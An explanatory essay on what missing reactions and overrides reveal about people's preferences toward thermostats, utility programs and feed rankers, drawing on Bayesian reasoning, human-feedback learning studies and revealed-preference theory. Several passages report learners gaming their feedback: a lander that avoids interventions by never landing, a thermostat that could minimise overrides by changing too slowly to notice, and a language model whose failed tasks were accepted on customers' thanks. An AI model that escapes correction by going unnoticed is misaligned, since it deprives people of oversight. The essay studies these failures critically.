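# Inferring preferences from people who rarely notice or correct a system

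## What background systems see of the people they serve

A background system acts for people continuously without asking them before each action. Examples include thermostats that write their own schedules, programs that electricity companies use to adjust air conditioners on hot afternoons, and software that orders posts on social media. Each needs some idea of what its users want. Ratings, survey answers and complaints would provide this directly, but they are scarce, so designers infer what people prefer from what they choose, such as the temperatures they pick and the posts they linger on. Economists call this method revealed preference.

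Inferring preferences from choices suits a shopper who takes one jar from a shelf of ten. It is less suited to cases where the system has already chosen and the person does nothing, which is how people respond to background systems most of the time. Someone may leave a thermostat alone because the room is comfortable, but they may also be out, asleep, resigned, or unaware that anything changed, and the record can look the same in every case.

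### A thermostat, a utility program and a feed

Google's Nest thermostats set a home's temperature on a weekly schedule. On older models, learning is on by default, and in the first days the schedule closely follows each adjustment, according to Google's *How Nest thermostats learn*. After about a week, the schedule changes only after at least two similar adjustments. Turning the heat up on a Monday and again on Tuesday changes the schedule for every weekday, while doing so on two consecutive Mondays changes it only for Mondays. The schedule uses only temperatures that someone has set at least once, according to Google's *How manually changing the Nest thermostat schedule affects Auto-Schedule*. The newest model also uses phone location and a motion sensor to time its night-time and energy-saving temperatures, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th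 gen)*.

Connected thermostats record much more than adjustments. The homes in Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Ecobee Donate Your Data 1,000 homes in 2017* supplied data every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and most of those times nobody was touching the thermostat. A resident who objects to the schedule can turn the ring on the device or open the app. If nobody does, the schedule stays, so the software in effect treats inaction as approval, even if it wasn't designed to infer approval.

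Utilities run demand response programs, which reduce or shift customers' electricity use to keep supply and demand in balance. *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover*, by Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty, describes one run by the public utility in Sacramento, California, with more than 30,000 participants. The utility may call up to fifteen events between June and September, though it called only six in 2025. Each event lasts at most four hours, during which the thermostats' manufacturers raise the setpoints in participating homes. In a sample event from Seattle City Light, another utility, a thermostat set to 69°F on an 86°F day goes up to 71°F at 5 pm and back to 69°F at 8 pm.

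The Sacramento utility measures the result by comparing participants' hourly electricity load with that of similar homes outside the program. Load is only a rough measure of how people feel about an event. Savings shrink as the hours pass, and Liddell and colleagues give two reasons. Heat enters the home until the air conditioner has to run again to hold the new setpoint, which doesn't indicate an objection. Some residents also object to the heat and turn the temperature back down.

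Residents can always turn the thermostat back. Changing the temperature on a Nest thermostat takes the home out of the event, although Google Nest's *How do I enroll in Rush Hour Rewards or Seasonal Savings* warns that people who do this repeatedly may lose some of the program's incentives. So a few of the residents who put up with a hot evening may do so for the money. They do at least know about the event. Google's *How Nest thermostats work with Rush Hour Rewards* says that residents get a message at least an hour before an afternoon event and see a notice on the thermostat while it runs, unless they have switched the messages off.

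St. John reports in *As utility costs rise, can 'background' smart thermostats offer relief?* that Renew Home, a company spun out of Google, adjusts the thermostats of about 5 million customers day by day. One of its executives described the goal as making these adjustments, or "shifts", "imperceptible". In the press release *Energy Shift Capacity* (2025), another executive spoke of millions of homes that "have chosen to turn on" the service. Yet according to the company's help page, *What is an Energy Shift?*, the standard shifts are on by default for users of Nest Renew, the wider service that includes them. Those users can override a single shift or turn all of them off in the settings, but someone who has never opened the settings page has hardly chosen to have them on.

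A social media feed ranker makes far more decisions than either. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) shows from the company's published code that each time a user opens the For You timeline on X, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts, predicts the user's engagement with them, such as clicks, replies and watch time, and filters out posts that are too old or already seen. Facebook's ranker scores about 500 posts, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*. It uses the average time a person spends on each post, how often in the past week they quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts, and how many videos they watched for more than 30 seconds in the past two weeks. A user who objects can hide a post, snooze or unfollow its author, press "Show less", report it, or switch to a view that lists posts by date.

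The company decides how much each of these traces counts, and it can change the weights even if users' tastes stay the same. X's ranker predicts replies, likes, profile clicks, video views and negative feedback for every post and adds the predictions together, each with its own weight. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the weights X published in August 2026 put a reply at 5.0, down from 13.5.

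### Reactions, and the lack of them

Explicit feedback is a signal someone gives to tell the system something, such as a rating, a survey answer, a complaint or a press of "Show less". Implicit feedback is behaviour with another purpose that the system uses as evidence of preference, such as a click or the time someone spends watching. An override is a person's change to a setting or action that the system chose. Most overrides are implicit feedback. For example, a resident who turns the thermostat down at six o'clock wants a cooler room and isn't trying to inform the utility. But an override can also be a deliberate message, as when an owner who dislikes a temperature follows Google's advice to turn the ring a few times until the thermostat learns.

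Even when someone overrides a system, their reason can be unclear. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (Korus-Du, Stevens and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 541 studies of home heating and concluded that the same override can reflect a wrong prediction, a wish for control, a compromise between residents, care for a vulnerable person, or a schedule the household can't afford.

Silence is the absence of a reaction from a person who could have reacted to what the system did. This requires exposure, meaning that the person must have seen the item or noticed the change. A resident who is at the office during an event has no exposure to it, and a Facebook user who closes the app after twenty posts has no exposure to the hundreds ranked below. In both cases the log contains no reaction, but this is not silence in the strict sense because the person had nothing to react to.

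Systems can only partly measure what people are exposed to. A feed can record which posts appeared on the screen, but not whether anyone read them. A motion sensor can detect someone walking down the hall without detecting whether they felt that the hall was two degrees warmer. When a ranker leaves out a post, the user has no way to tell that it is missing.

Designers also interpret inaction in opposite ways. A thermostat schedule that nobody touches stays in force, so inaction counts in its favour. When a Facebook user quickly scrolls past a friend's posts, Facebook uses that behaviour to predict whether the user will scroll past a post instead of engaging with it, so a lack of interest presumably counts against the friend. Both interpretations are plausible, but each is an assumption that someone built into the system and that would not have come from the data alone.

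The last basic term is default, which is what happens if a person does nothing. Learning that is on from the start is a default, and so is a standard Energy Shift. People often keep defaults they don't particularly like, so their silence about a default is harder to interpret than their silence about a setting they chose.

### Four senses of "what people want"

Suppose a utility raises the thermostat setpoint in a woman's flat from 69 to 71 on a hot evening, and she leaves it there. The log records only that she left it, and in that sense she chose 71. She might have chosen differently if she had noticed the change. Perhaps she was cooking, thought the warmth came from the oven, and would have turned the thermostat back had she known. What she would endorse on reflection may differ again. After thinking about her bill and the risk of blackouts, she might want the utility to make exactly this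 change, even on evenings when her first impulse would be to undo it.

What is good for a person can differ from what she chooses, notices or endorses. An older person who keeps the heating low all winter to save money may notice the cold and stand by her decision, and still come to harm. Korus-Du and colleagues warn that anyone who looks only at energy use can mistake harmful underheating for successful conservation.

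The four senses can diverge at least as easily in feeds. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, distinguish the preferences that behaviour reveals from those people state when asked, and both from reflective preferences, which people form by considering their goals and how they want to spend their attention. In one example, a viewer watches several video game clips, then dislikes the next one when she realises that they have drawn her in. She chose to watch the clips, and her dislike is a first hint of what she would endorse. A stated preference is best treated as evidence about endorsement, since people can answer a question without thinking much about it. Barua and colleagues add that users may not notice when a feed has drifted away from what they want, so choosing can differ from choosing with notice here too.

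A person's silence is better evidence of some things than of others. If she noticed that a system had changed the heating, could easily have reversed the change and let it stand, her silence is some evidence of what she chooses when she notices. Inferring what she would endorse takes a further assumption, and judging what is good for her takes outside evidence, such as the actual temperature of the room. In a shared home, it also matters whose silence it is, because the account holder may not be the person who is cold.

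### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how far a piece of evidence should shift a belief. The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

In an invented example, a utility believes before an event that 60 of 100 households don't mind a warmer evening and 40 do. Those who don't mind never override. Half of those who mind override, and the rest fail to notice or can't be bothered. After the event, the utility has 20 overrides and 80 homes with no reaction. Of those 80, 60 don't mind, which is 75 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result. The odds that a household doesn't mind start at 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. A household that doesn't mind is certain not to override, while one that minds has an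 even chance of not overriding, so the lack of a reaction is moderate evidence that doubles the odds to 3 to 1.

If the change is instead so gentle that only one in ten of the households that mind it overrides it, 4 households override it and 96 do not react. Of those 96, 60 do not mind the change, which is 62.5 percent. The utility's estimate started at 60 percent, so it has learned almost nothing, even though its log looks better than before. A company that makes its adjustments imperceptible also removes most of the evidence that people approve of them.

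Background systems act often, but repeated silence isn't always further evidence that a household doesn't mind. If each household that minds had an independent one-in-ten chance of overriding at every event, ten events without an override would raise the probability that a silent household doesn't mind from 60 to about 81 percent. But perhaps the same 4 of the 40 households that mind override every time and the other 36 never notice. Then the first event without an override would raise the probability to 62.5 percent, and later ones would add nothing.

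### Why asking about everything does not help

A feed that scores 500 posts at a sitting cannot ask its user about each one, and where asking is feasible, the answers get worse as the questions multiply. *Collaborative filtering to capture AI user's preferences as norms* (Serramia, Criado and Luck, 2023) argues that constant questioning annoys people and leads them to accept the default settings automatically. It cites a finding by Kretschmer and colleagues that users ignore cookie banners 70 percent of the time and click them for privacy reasons only 10 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the coding assistant approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, but habit would also produce a rate that high. A European Commission proposal, summarised in Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's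 Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe*, would address "consent fatigue" by barring companies from repeating a consent request for the same purpose within six months.

A question can also go unanswered, in which case the designer learns nothing about the person's preferences. The newest Nest thermostat has a mode that sends each schedule change to the owner's phone for approval. Google says that if the owner has turned off push notifications, the suggestions wait in an inbox inside the app. An owner who never opens that inbox has neither accepted nor refused them. Feeds have a similar problem. Barua and colleagues report that surveys inside feeds are usually too sparse and too general to model one person's preferences, and that people seldom use the controls.

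A few well-timed questions may still draw honest answers, and Serramia and colleagues suggest predicting the rest from people with similar known preferences. Most actions will still have no answer attached, so anyone who builds or judges a background system has to decide how to interpret inaction. By Bayes' rule, silence is evidence of approval if contented people stay silent more often than discontented ones, and the evidence is stronger when the difference is larger. The difference is arguably large for a thermostat, since people feel heat and the ring is a few steps away. That argument is weaker for a shift that its makers designed to go unnoticed, and weaker still for the posts a feed never showed.

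## Working out what a missing reaction can mean

How much a designer can learn from a log without reactions depends mostly on how often dissatisfied people react. The log doesn't show who is dissatisfied, so the designer can't calculate this rate from it, but can estimate the rate in parts.

### Four steps from discomfort to a reaction

Consider a man whose bedroom has been too warm since his thermostat began adjusting itself. Before anything reaches the log, he has to notice the warmth, which he won't do while he is out. He has to trace it to the thermostat and not to the weather. He has to know how to object, which may mean finding a settings page in an app that his landlord installed. Then he has to think it worth the effort. If he drops out at any step, the log shows nothing, so his chance of reacting is the product of four probabilities:

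P(reacts) = P(notices) × P(traces it to the system) × P(knows how to object) × P(thinks it worth the effort)

Each probability applies only to people who got through the steps before it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of unhappy people notice the effect on a given day. Of those, 70 percent trace it to the system. Of those who trace it, 60 percent know how to object, and half of the people who know how bother to do so. Then 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 10.5 percent, of unhappy people object that day. About nine in ten do not, even though at least half of the people who reach each step get through it.

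The chance that someone reacts is the product of the chances of each step, so it stays low if any one step is unlikely. A utility that messages every participant before an event makes them much more likely to notice a change and trace it to its cause. But if only one in ten unhappy participants can find out how to opt out of the event, at most one in ten will do so.

People give up on correcting a system even when objecting looks easy. *Feedback by Design* (2026) finds that chatbot users who recognise a problem often give vague or insufficient feedback, and swing between very short replies and giving up on the exchange. These users could object by typing a sentence in a conversation they were already having. Someone who first has to find a thermostat app is presumably more likely to give up.

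### One quiet day, and thirty

To turn the illustration into an estimate, suppose 20 percent of a system's users are unhappy with what it does, and an unhappy user reacts on 10.5 percent of days. Contented users react on 1 percent of days, perhaps because they press something by mistake or want an exception for a guest. A quiet day is one with no reaction in the log, whether or not the user noticed anything to react to.

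Out of 1,000 users, 200 are unhappy and 800 are contented. On a given day, 179 of the unhappy users and 792 of the contented ones are quiet. Unhappy users make up 18.4 percent of those 971 quiet users, so one quiet day lowers the estimated chance that a user is unhappy from 20 percent to 18.4 percent.

How much a designer can infer from thirty quiet days depends on how the days are related. Suppose first that each day is independent, so that a man who missed the warmth on Monday is as likely as anyone else to notice it on Tuesday. An unhappy user then has a 3.6 percent chance of going thirty days without reacting, and a happy user has a 74 percent chance. The estimated chance that a quiet user is unhappy falls to about 1 percent, and the designer would conclude that almost everyone who stayed quiet for the month is happy.

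Suppose that 60 percent of unhappy users can never react, because they don't know the system exists, have no access to its controls, or decided long ago that complaining is pointless. The other 40 percent react on about 26 percent of days, so the average across all unhappy users is still 10.5 percent. After one quiet day, the estimated chance that a user is unhappy is 18 percent, as before. After thirty days, nearly everyone who can react has done so at least once, but the 60 percent who can't are still quiet. An unhappy user therefore has a 60 percent chance of a quiet month, compared with 74 percent for a contented user, and the estimate is about 17 percent. The last twenty-nine days lowered it by 1.5 percentage points, roughly as much as the first day did.

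Two models that agree about any single day can put the probability that a user is unhappy at 1 percent and 17 percent after a quiet month. They differ in why people fail to react. If people are out, asleep or busy, the cause varies from day to day, and quiet days add up as evidence. If they lack the password, never look at a default, or blame the old building for the heat, the cause can last for years, and the designer learns nothing new from each further quiet day. However long the quiet lasts, the odds of unhappiness can't fall below their starting value times the share of unhappy users who can never react. If that share is 60 percent and the odds start at 1 to 4, they can't fall below 0.6 to 4, which is a probability of 13 percent.

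A very long silence can even cancel the evidence from the first days. If 60 percent of the contented users are also unable to react, the estimated chance that a quiet user is unhappy falls at first, then returns to 20 percent after a year. By then the users who are still quiet are the ones who can't react, and they are as likely to be unhappy as anyone else.

The log can help somewhat to choose between the models. If days were independent, reactions would be spread over most of the unhappy users, so a log in which the same few users react again and again is evidence against independence. But suppose that 20 users in a group of 100 are unhappy, and 12 of those 20 can never react. In another group of 100, only 8 are unhappy, and all 8 can react. Both logs would show eight users reacting often and the rest hardly ever. To tell the groups apart, someone has to ask the quiet users, or find out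 whether they noticed anything.

### When a trainer gives no feedback

Researchers modeled silence mathematically more than a decade ago in an easier setting, where a person trains a program by rewarding and punishing what it does. Earlier programs either ignored actions that drew no feedback or counted them as a reward of zero. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) argued in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* that both methods can waste information, because trainers differ in what they leave without comment. If a dog trainer gives treats for success and otherwise does nothing, the lack of a treat suggests that the dog hasn't succeeded.

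Their model, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning or SABL, works as follows. The trainer watches an action and judges whether it was right, making a mistake with probability ε. If she thinks it was right, she gives no feedback with probability μ₊ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was wrong, she gives no feedback with probability μ₋ and otherwise punishes it. Adding up the ways in which silence can come about gives:

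P(no feedback | action right) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(no feedback | action wrong) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The difference between the two lines is (1 − 2ε)(μ₊ − μ₋). As long as the trainer judges correctly more than half the time, what her silence means depends only on whether she tends to withhold feedback from right actions or from wrong ones.

For example, a program that picks one of four moves at random has a 25 percent chance of being right, and its trainer misjudges 5 percent of moves. If she mostly rewards, she might stay silent after 10 percent of the moves she thinks are right (μ₊ = 0.1) and 90 percent of those she thinks are wrong (μ₋ = 0.9). Allowing for her errors, silence then follows 14 percent of right moves and 86 percent of wrong ones, so it lowers the chance that the move was right from 25 to about 5 percent. If she mostly punishes, the two values are swapped and silence raises the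 chance to 67 percent. If she responds to right and wrong moves equally often, silence leaves it at 25 percent.

To see which strategies people use, Loftin and colleagues had volunteers teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a field. A rat appeared every two seconds from one of twelve points, and the volunteer could press a key to reward or punish the dog's move. The researchers called a strategy balanced if the trainer responded to more than half of the right moves and more than half of the wrong ones. They counted 93 balanced cases, 125 reward-focused, 6 punishment-focused and 3 inactive, meaning that the trainer responded to fewer than half of the moves of either kind. The 2014 paper gives these as numbers of participants, but *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, a longer account by Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), explains that they are training sessions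 run by 105 people.

The mix depends on who is teaching. Some of the volunteers came from dog-training communities, and in the first study people with more dog-training experience were more likely to rely on rewards. When paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk did the same task, about 86 percent of sessions were balanced, whether the learner looked like a dog, a robot, a snake or an arrow. Punishment-focused trainers, whose silence means "right", were rare in both groups.

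A designer who treats silence as approval is therefore assuming a strategy that hardly anyone chose when praise was as easy to give as blame. The assumption is more reasonable for a thermostat, which has no key for praise, so a resident can only correct it or do nothing. But a punishment-focused trainer corrects most of the mistakes she sees, while the unhappy user in the illustration reacts on only 10.5 percent of days. Under Loftin and colleagues' definitions, that user is inactive, a type they saw in 3 of 227 sessions and left out of their later simulations because it was so uncommon.

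### Learning the strategy along with the task

A program seldom knows its trainer's strategy in advance, so the researchers built a variant, I-SABL, that infers it. The variant begins with a random guess at the right behaviour. Given that guess, it works out which values of μ₊ and μ₋ fit the record of rewards, punishments and silences. Then, for each situation, it picks the action with the highest score:

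α × (rewards − punishments) + β × (times without feedback)

The weight α is positive for any trainer who is right more often than wrong. The weight β is positive if silence has mostly followed right actions, negative if it has mostly followed wrong ones, and near zero for a balanced trainer. The program repeats the two steps until its estimate stops changing. It learns what silence means from situations where explicit feedback has already shown the right answer, then applies that meaning elsewhere. It would have little to start from if the log contained almost nothing but missing reactions.

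In the first user study, the dog learned the whole task in 53 percent of sessions with SABL, against 17 and 19 percent with two programs that treated feedback as points to add up. This result supports interpreting silence less than it appears to, because the version of SABL in the study assumed a balanced trainer and so ignored silence. Its lead must come from how it used explicit feedback. The second study did test interpreting silence, and I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in 50 percent of sessions, against 23 percent for plain SABL. I-SABL's advantage in speed appeared only late in training, once the trainer had given enough explicit feedback to reveal a strategy. Only 26 people completed a session in that study, and many had experience with dogs, which made reward-focused training common and silence unusually informative.

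Loftin and colleagues also ran simulations in which they knew the trainer's strategy and could give the program a wrong assumption about it. The table shows the average number of steps before the program identified the right behaviour in a small grid world.

| Simulated trainer | Program infers the strategy | Assumes balanced | Assumes mostly rewards | Assumes mostly punishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
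| Balanced | 44 | 47 | 67 | 66 |
| Mostly rewards | 69 | 153 | 65 | failed in most runs |
| Mostly punishes | 76 | 191 | failed in most runs | 51 |

When the trainer favoured rewards or punishments, a program that ignored silence, as the balanced assumption does, learned two to four times slower than one that interpreted silence correctly. A program that gave silence the opposite meaning usually failed to learn the task at all. A designer who is unsure what silence means therefore risks less by ignoring it than by guessing, at least when there is explicit feedback to learn from.

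A correct guess about what silence means can become wrong if the trainer changes strategy. In the first volunteer study, the trainer kept one strategy throughout in about 85 percent of sessions, but in 7 percent the trainer began by mostly rewarding and later punished mistakes as well, so silence after a wrong move became rarer. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that feedback also depends on what the trainer has come to expect. People watched a virtual dog walk to a goal and rated each step from −50 to 50. They rated the same middling step about 10 on average if they had previously seen the dog perform badly, and about −18 if its previous performance had been equally middling.

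On this view, people react to changes from the usual, and trainers give less praise as good behaviour becomes routine. Silence then means something like "as expected". If people treat their heating the same way, a resident who has lived with a cold hall for three winters may react only when it gets colder, so their silence would not be evidence that they like the temperature.

### When "no news is good news" seemed to work

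*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) gives better support to the optimistic reading. The researchers asked 26 volunteers to judge a Pac-Man character's moves in recorded games by pressing one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. Everyone watched the same moves, so differences in the data could not come from the games. The volunteers were silent about 30 percent of the time. When the researchers trained a program on these judgements, it scored better if they counted silence as "good" than as "bad".

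A control run weakens this result. The researchers also trained the program on made-up data with every move labeled good, and again with every move labeled bad. The all-good data worked significantly better, which indicates that the recorded moves were better than random ones. Counting silence as approval could therefore have helped even if the teachers' silences had carried no information. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge that this accounts for part of their finding and call for tests in settings with other proportions of good and bad moves. Testing a thermostat that is already right most of the time raises the same problem. Treating silence as approval will look accurate, but the test won't show whether the quiet hours differ from the rest.

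The researchers also told 13 of the teachers that the program would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. They measured the quality of the data by the program's average score over 1,000 games. On the harder board, the program scored 354 with no teacher and 413 with teachers who had heard nothing about silence. When teachers believed that silence meant "good", the score fell to 371, which lost about 70 percent of the improvement that teaching had brought. When they believed it meant "bad", the score was almost unchanged at 410. All the teachers gave these judgements last, so tiredness might explain a general decline, but it can't easily explain why only one group's data got worse.

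Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may already tend to mean "good" by silence and that instructions only disturb the habit, though their data can't confirm this. The scores do show that announcing a convention doesn't ensure that people will follow it usefully. A notice saying "we will treat silence as agreement" may give a company legal or procedural cover, but it doesn't make the missing responses better evidence of what people want.

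Both experiments make silence look more informative than it is in everyday use. The teachers watched every move on a screen that showed them little else, and the Pac-Man game paused after each action to give them time to judge it. They knew which program they were judging, had practised with the keys, and had volunteered in order to teach. Of the four steps, noticing, tracing and knowing how to object were all close to certain, and the fourth, effort, was a single keystroke. Silence in these studies was therefore mostly a choice, whereas much of the silence in a thermostat's log comes from people who never got as far as deciding whether to object.

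### Recent work on people who don't intervene

Robotics researchers have worked on the same question since at least 2020, because a person who supervises a robot spends much of the time not touching it. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, add a model of why the person holds back. They start from the optimistic reading: if the supervisor chose not to take over, the robot's actions were already good enough. Their formula makes the choice depend on effort:

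P(intervenes) = Φ(value of the person's own action − value expected from the robot − c)

Here Φ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and c is the burden of intervening. When c is high, people step in only to prevent something much worse than what they would do themselves. The formula uses what the person expects the robot to do, since supervisors usually have to decide whether to step in before they see the action.

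In a study where ten people supervised a robot arm that had to fit a block through a hole, participants took control 30 to 40 percent of the time. The model predicted their takeovers better than a neural network without this structure or a rule that always predicted no takeover. So non-intervention can carry usable information when people are watching closely. But Korkmaz and Bıyık set c by hand and assume that people predict the robot accurately. Setting c is the hard part for a background system, because mild discomfort when objecting is easy and serious discomfort when objecting is hard can both produce a log with no objections.

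Even a supervisor who never misses anything may leave most of the task unspecified. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) consider the behaviours that would draw no intervention. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best behaviour remains, but if the supervisor stops only one dangerous action, many behaviours remain, and some are useless. The researchers trained a simulated lunar lander under a supervisor that intervened when the craft came down too fast near the ground. A program that learned only to avoid interventions stayed away from the ground and never landed.

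They address this by keeping the program close to a policy that already encodes some knowledge of the task, and with this addition the lander learned to land. That knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the interventions. When Pronovost and colleagues built the starting policy from the intervention signal alone, it succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, and further training hardly improved it. All the supervisors in these experiments were simulated, but the argument also applies to a thermostat designed to minimise overrides. It could do so by keeping people comfortable, or by changing the temperature too slowly for them to notice.

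Real supervisors' reactions are harder to interpret than simulated ones. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to take over after progress had stalled. A missing reaction at one moment is therefore weak evidence about the action taken at that moment, since the person may still be waiting to see how things turn out. The takeovers were also unreliable as corrections, because the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 percent of cases.

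People's expectations of a system also affect when they correct it. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, cite their earlier finding that people intervene sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. If that holds elsewhere, people may be more patient with a clumsy system than with a good one, and comparing two systems by how rarely people correct them could favour the worse one.

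This caution goes furthest in work on language models. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a small model do shopping tasks by day and retrained it each night on the attempts that a second model judged successful from the customer's reaction. One version of the second model mistook polite farewells such as "thank you so much for trying" for approval, and three of five runs collapsed after the first night. A later version treated silence and moving on without comment as unclear, so the small model wasn't trained on those attempts. For two weeks, four of the five runs with this version stayed close to runs trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 their scores had fallen from between 53 and 60 out of 100 to between 9 and 22. They had been learning from only about two attempts a day, though Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open.

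In a further experiment, the model served airline and retail customers who could not see whether it had changed their bookings or orders. The second model interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted had failed. The customers were simulated, but real people's reactions can't convey information they lack either. If sincere thanks from someone who can't see the outcome are poor evidence of success, that person's silence is unlikely to be better evidence.

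## Choosing an assumption that links behaviour to preference

Suppose a designer knows that a resident noticed her thermostat, knew how to change it and left it at 19 °C. That doesn't show what she prefers. She may be saving money, deferring to a flatmate or enjoying the temperature. To infer her preference from her behaviour, the designer needs an assumption that links the two. Economists have argued about which one to use since the 1930s.

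### A test of consistency

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility, a measure of how much a person values something, from the theory of what consumers buy. Economists widely thought nobody could measure utility (Beck, 2024, *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*), and Samuelson hoped to derive the same predictions from choices alone. If a shopper takes one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the one she took.

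A single choice can't contradict itself, but two choices can contradict each other. Samuelson's consistency condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that someone who reveals a preference for A over B doesn't reveal a preference for B over A on another occasion. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, write the comparison in terms of prices p and quantities x. The bundle bought at time t is revealed preferred to a bundle y if

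pₜ · xₜ ≥ pₜ · y

which means that y would have cost no more at that day's prices.

For example, suppose heating costs $2 an hour and coffee $1 a cup, and a household buys 10 hours and 5 cups for $25. It could have bought 5 hours and 10 cups for $20, so its choice reveals a preference for the warmer bundle. The next week the prices swap, and the household buys 5 hours and 10 cups for $25, when the warmer bundle would have cost only $20. The two purchases break the axiom, and no fixed ranking of the bundles can explain both.

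Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition in 1950 to rule out longer loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed that if a finite list of purchases passes a slightly relaxed version, some utility function fits the whole list. Economists can use that function to predict what the household would buy on other budgets, but passing doesn't show that the household has any such function in mind. The theorem also assumes that some nearby bundle would always make the household a little better off. Without that assumption, indifference between all bundles would explain any list, so no list could fail the test.

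A thermostat that nobody touches passes the consistency test for a similar reason. Its log contains the same choice repeated many times, so no two entries can conflict, and their consistency is no evidence that the resident likes 19 °C.

The method also requires a known set of options and a real choice among them. A shopper's budget and the shop's prices determine what else she could have bought. With a thermostat, the designer has to decide what the alternatives were. If the resident would have needed ten minutes to recover a password, leaving the setting alone shows at most that a warmer room wasn't worth ten minutes to her. If she never considered changing the setting, she didn't make a choice.

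### Options that nobody turned down

Someone who is unaware of an option hasn't rejected it. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, distinguishes being unaware of something from being uninformed about it. A resident who wonders whether the utility will raise her setpoint tonight is uninformed, while one who has never imagined that a utility could do this is unaware, so she has no opinion about whether it will.

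Schipper shows that the difference between being unaware of an event and being certain it won't happen could in principle appear in behaviour. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen doesn't care what she would gain or lose if it did, but she does care what she gains or loses if it doesn't. If she is unaware of the event, neither set of payoffs affects her choices. Schipper gives the example of an investor who buys a firm without noticing all the liabilities in the small print. The investor would still buy the firm if one of those unnoticed liabilities were larger.

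A household may accept a thermostat's terms without learning that they permit evening temperature adjustments. It would then accept the terms whether they allowed a change of one degree or three. So if just as many households sign up when the terms allow three degrees as when they allow one, a designer has some reason to suspect that they don't know about the adjustments. The sign-ups don't show that households find three degrees acceptable.

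### Choosing something without preferring it

Even people who know their options can choose one they don't prefer. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, describes two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy lets the second choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large apple. The first boy says he would have taken the small one himself. The second sees no grounds for complaint, since the first got the apple he would have chosen. The complaint makes sense only if the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of politeness rather than because he preferred it.

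People who share a home often choose settings to suit someone else. A woman might leave the heating at 19 °C because her flatmate likes it that way, though she would prefer it warmer. A system that inferred her preference from the heating log would keep her room at 19 °C even after the flatmate moved out.

Sen also discussed the old story of an ass that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. Doing nothing is one of its options, so an observer who infers preference from choice must conclude that it preferred to starve, even though it would have preferred either haystack. The observer would make the same mistake about a resident who can't decide between five heating schedules and so keeps the default.

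Hédoin (2016) explains in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* that modern defenders of the theory reply that they don't deny motives such as courtesy. On their view, a preference just describes the pattern of choice, whatever produced it. This reply works for a utility company that only wants to predict whether this resident will touch the dial, but it doesn't help a system that has to decide what temperature would suit her.

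Beliefs also make it hard to infer preferences from behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that a preference is a person's ranking of the options in light of everything she considers relevant, and that it produces a choice only together with her beliefs. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, Hausman (2024) borrows an example from Francesco Guala in which two men eat at the same pizzeria despite having opposite preferences. One likes it best, while the other prefers a rival that he wrongly believes is closed.

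A resident may leave her thermostat alone on a hot evening because she wrongly believes that the utility has locked it. Correcting that belief could change her behaviour at once without changing her preference. Hausman adds that people have preferences about outcomes they never get to choose, such as who wins an election. A feed user may prefer a ranker that ignores watch time, but if no setting offers one, the user's clicks can't reveal that preference.

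Choices can also change with features of a situation that shouldn't matter. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule: A counts as better than B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, under any presentation of the choice. Suppose a resident keeps 19 °C when an app preselects 19 and keeps 21 when it preselects 21. Under the rule, neither temperature counts as better, and the designer would need other evidence to separate her preference from the effect of the default. If she chooses 19 over 16 under every presentation, the designer can at least rank 19 above 16.

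Bernheim and Rangel also allowed an analyst to discard choices when outside evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options or wasn't paying attention. Discarding those choices can settle more comparisons, but a thermostat log rarely contains such evidence. If the analyst instead discarded every quiet day on which the resident might not have been paying attention, few quiet days would be left.

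### Is there a rational self underneath?

Many economists treat framing effects as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen if she had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that these economists implicitly imagine a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They expect to find consistent preferences once they remove the shell, but psychology gives little reason to think that any are there.

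Suppose a resident makes no errors with her thermostat. She understands her bill, remembers the settings and can use the app without effort. She might still be happy at 19 °C in a house where 19 is usual, and at 21 °C in a house where 21 is usual. Neither response is a mistake, so correcting for mistakes leaves no single preferred temperature for the designer to find.

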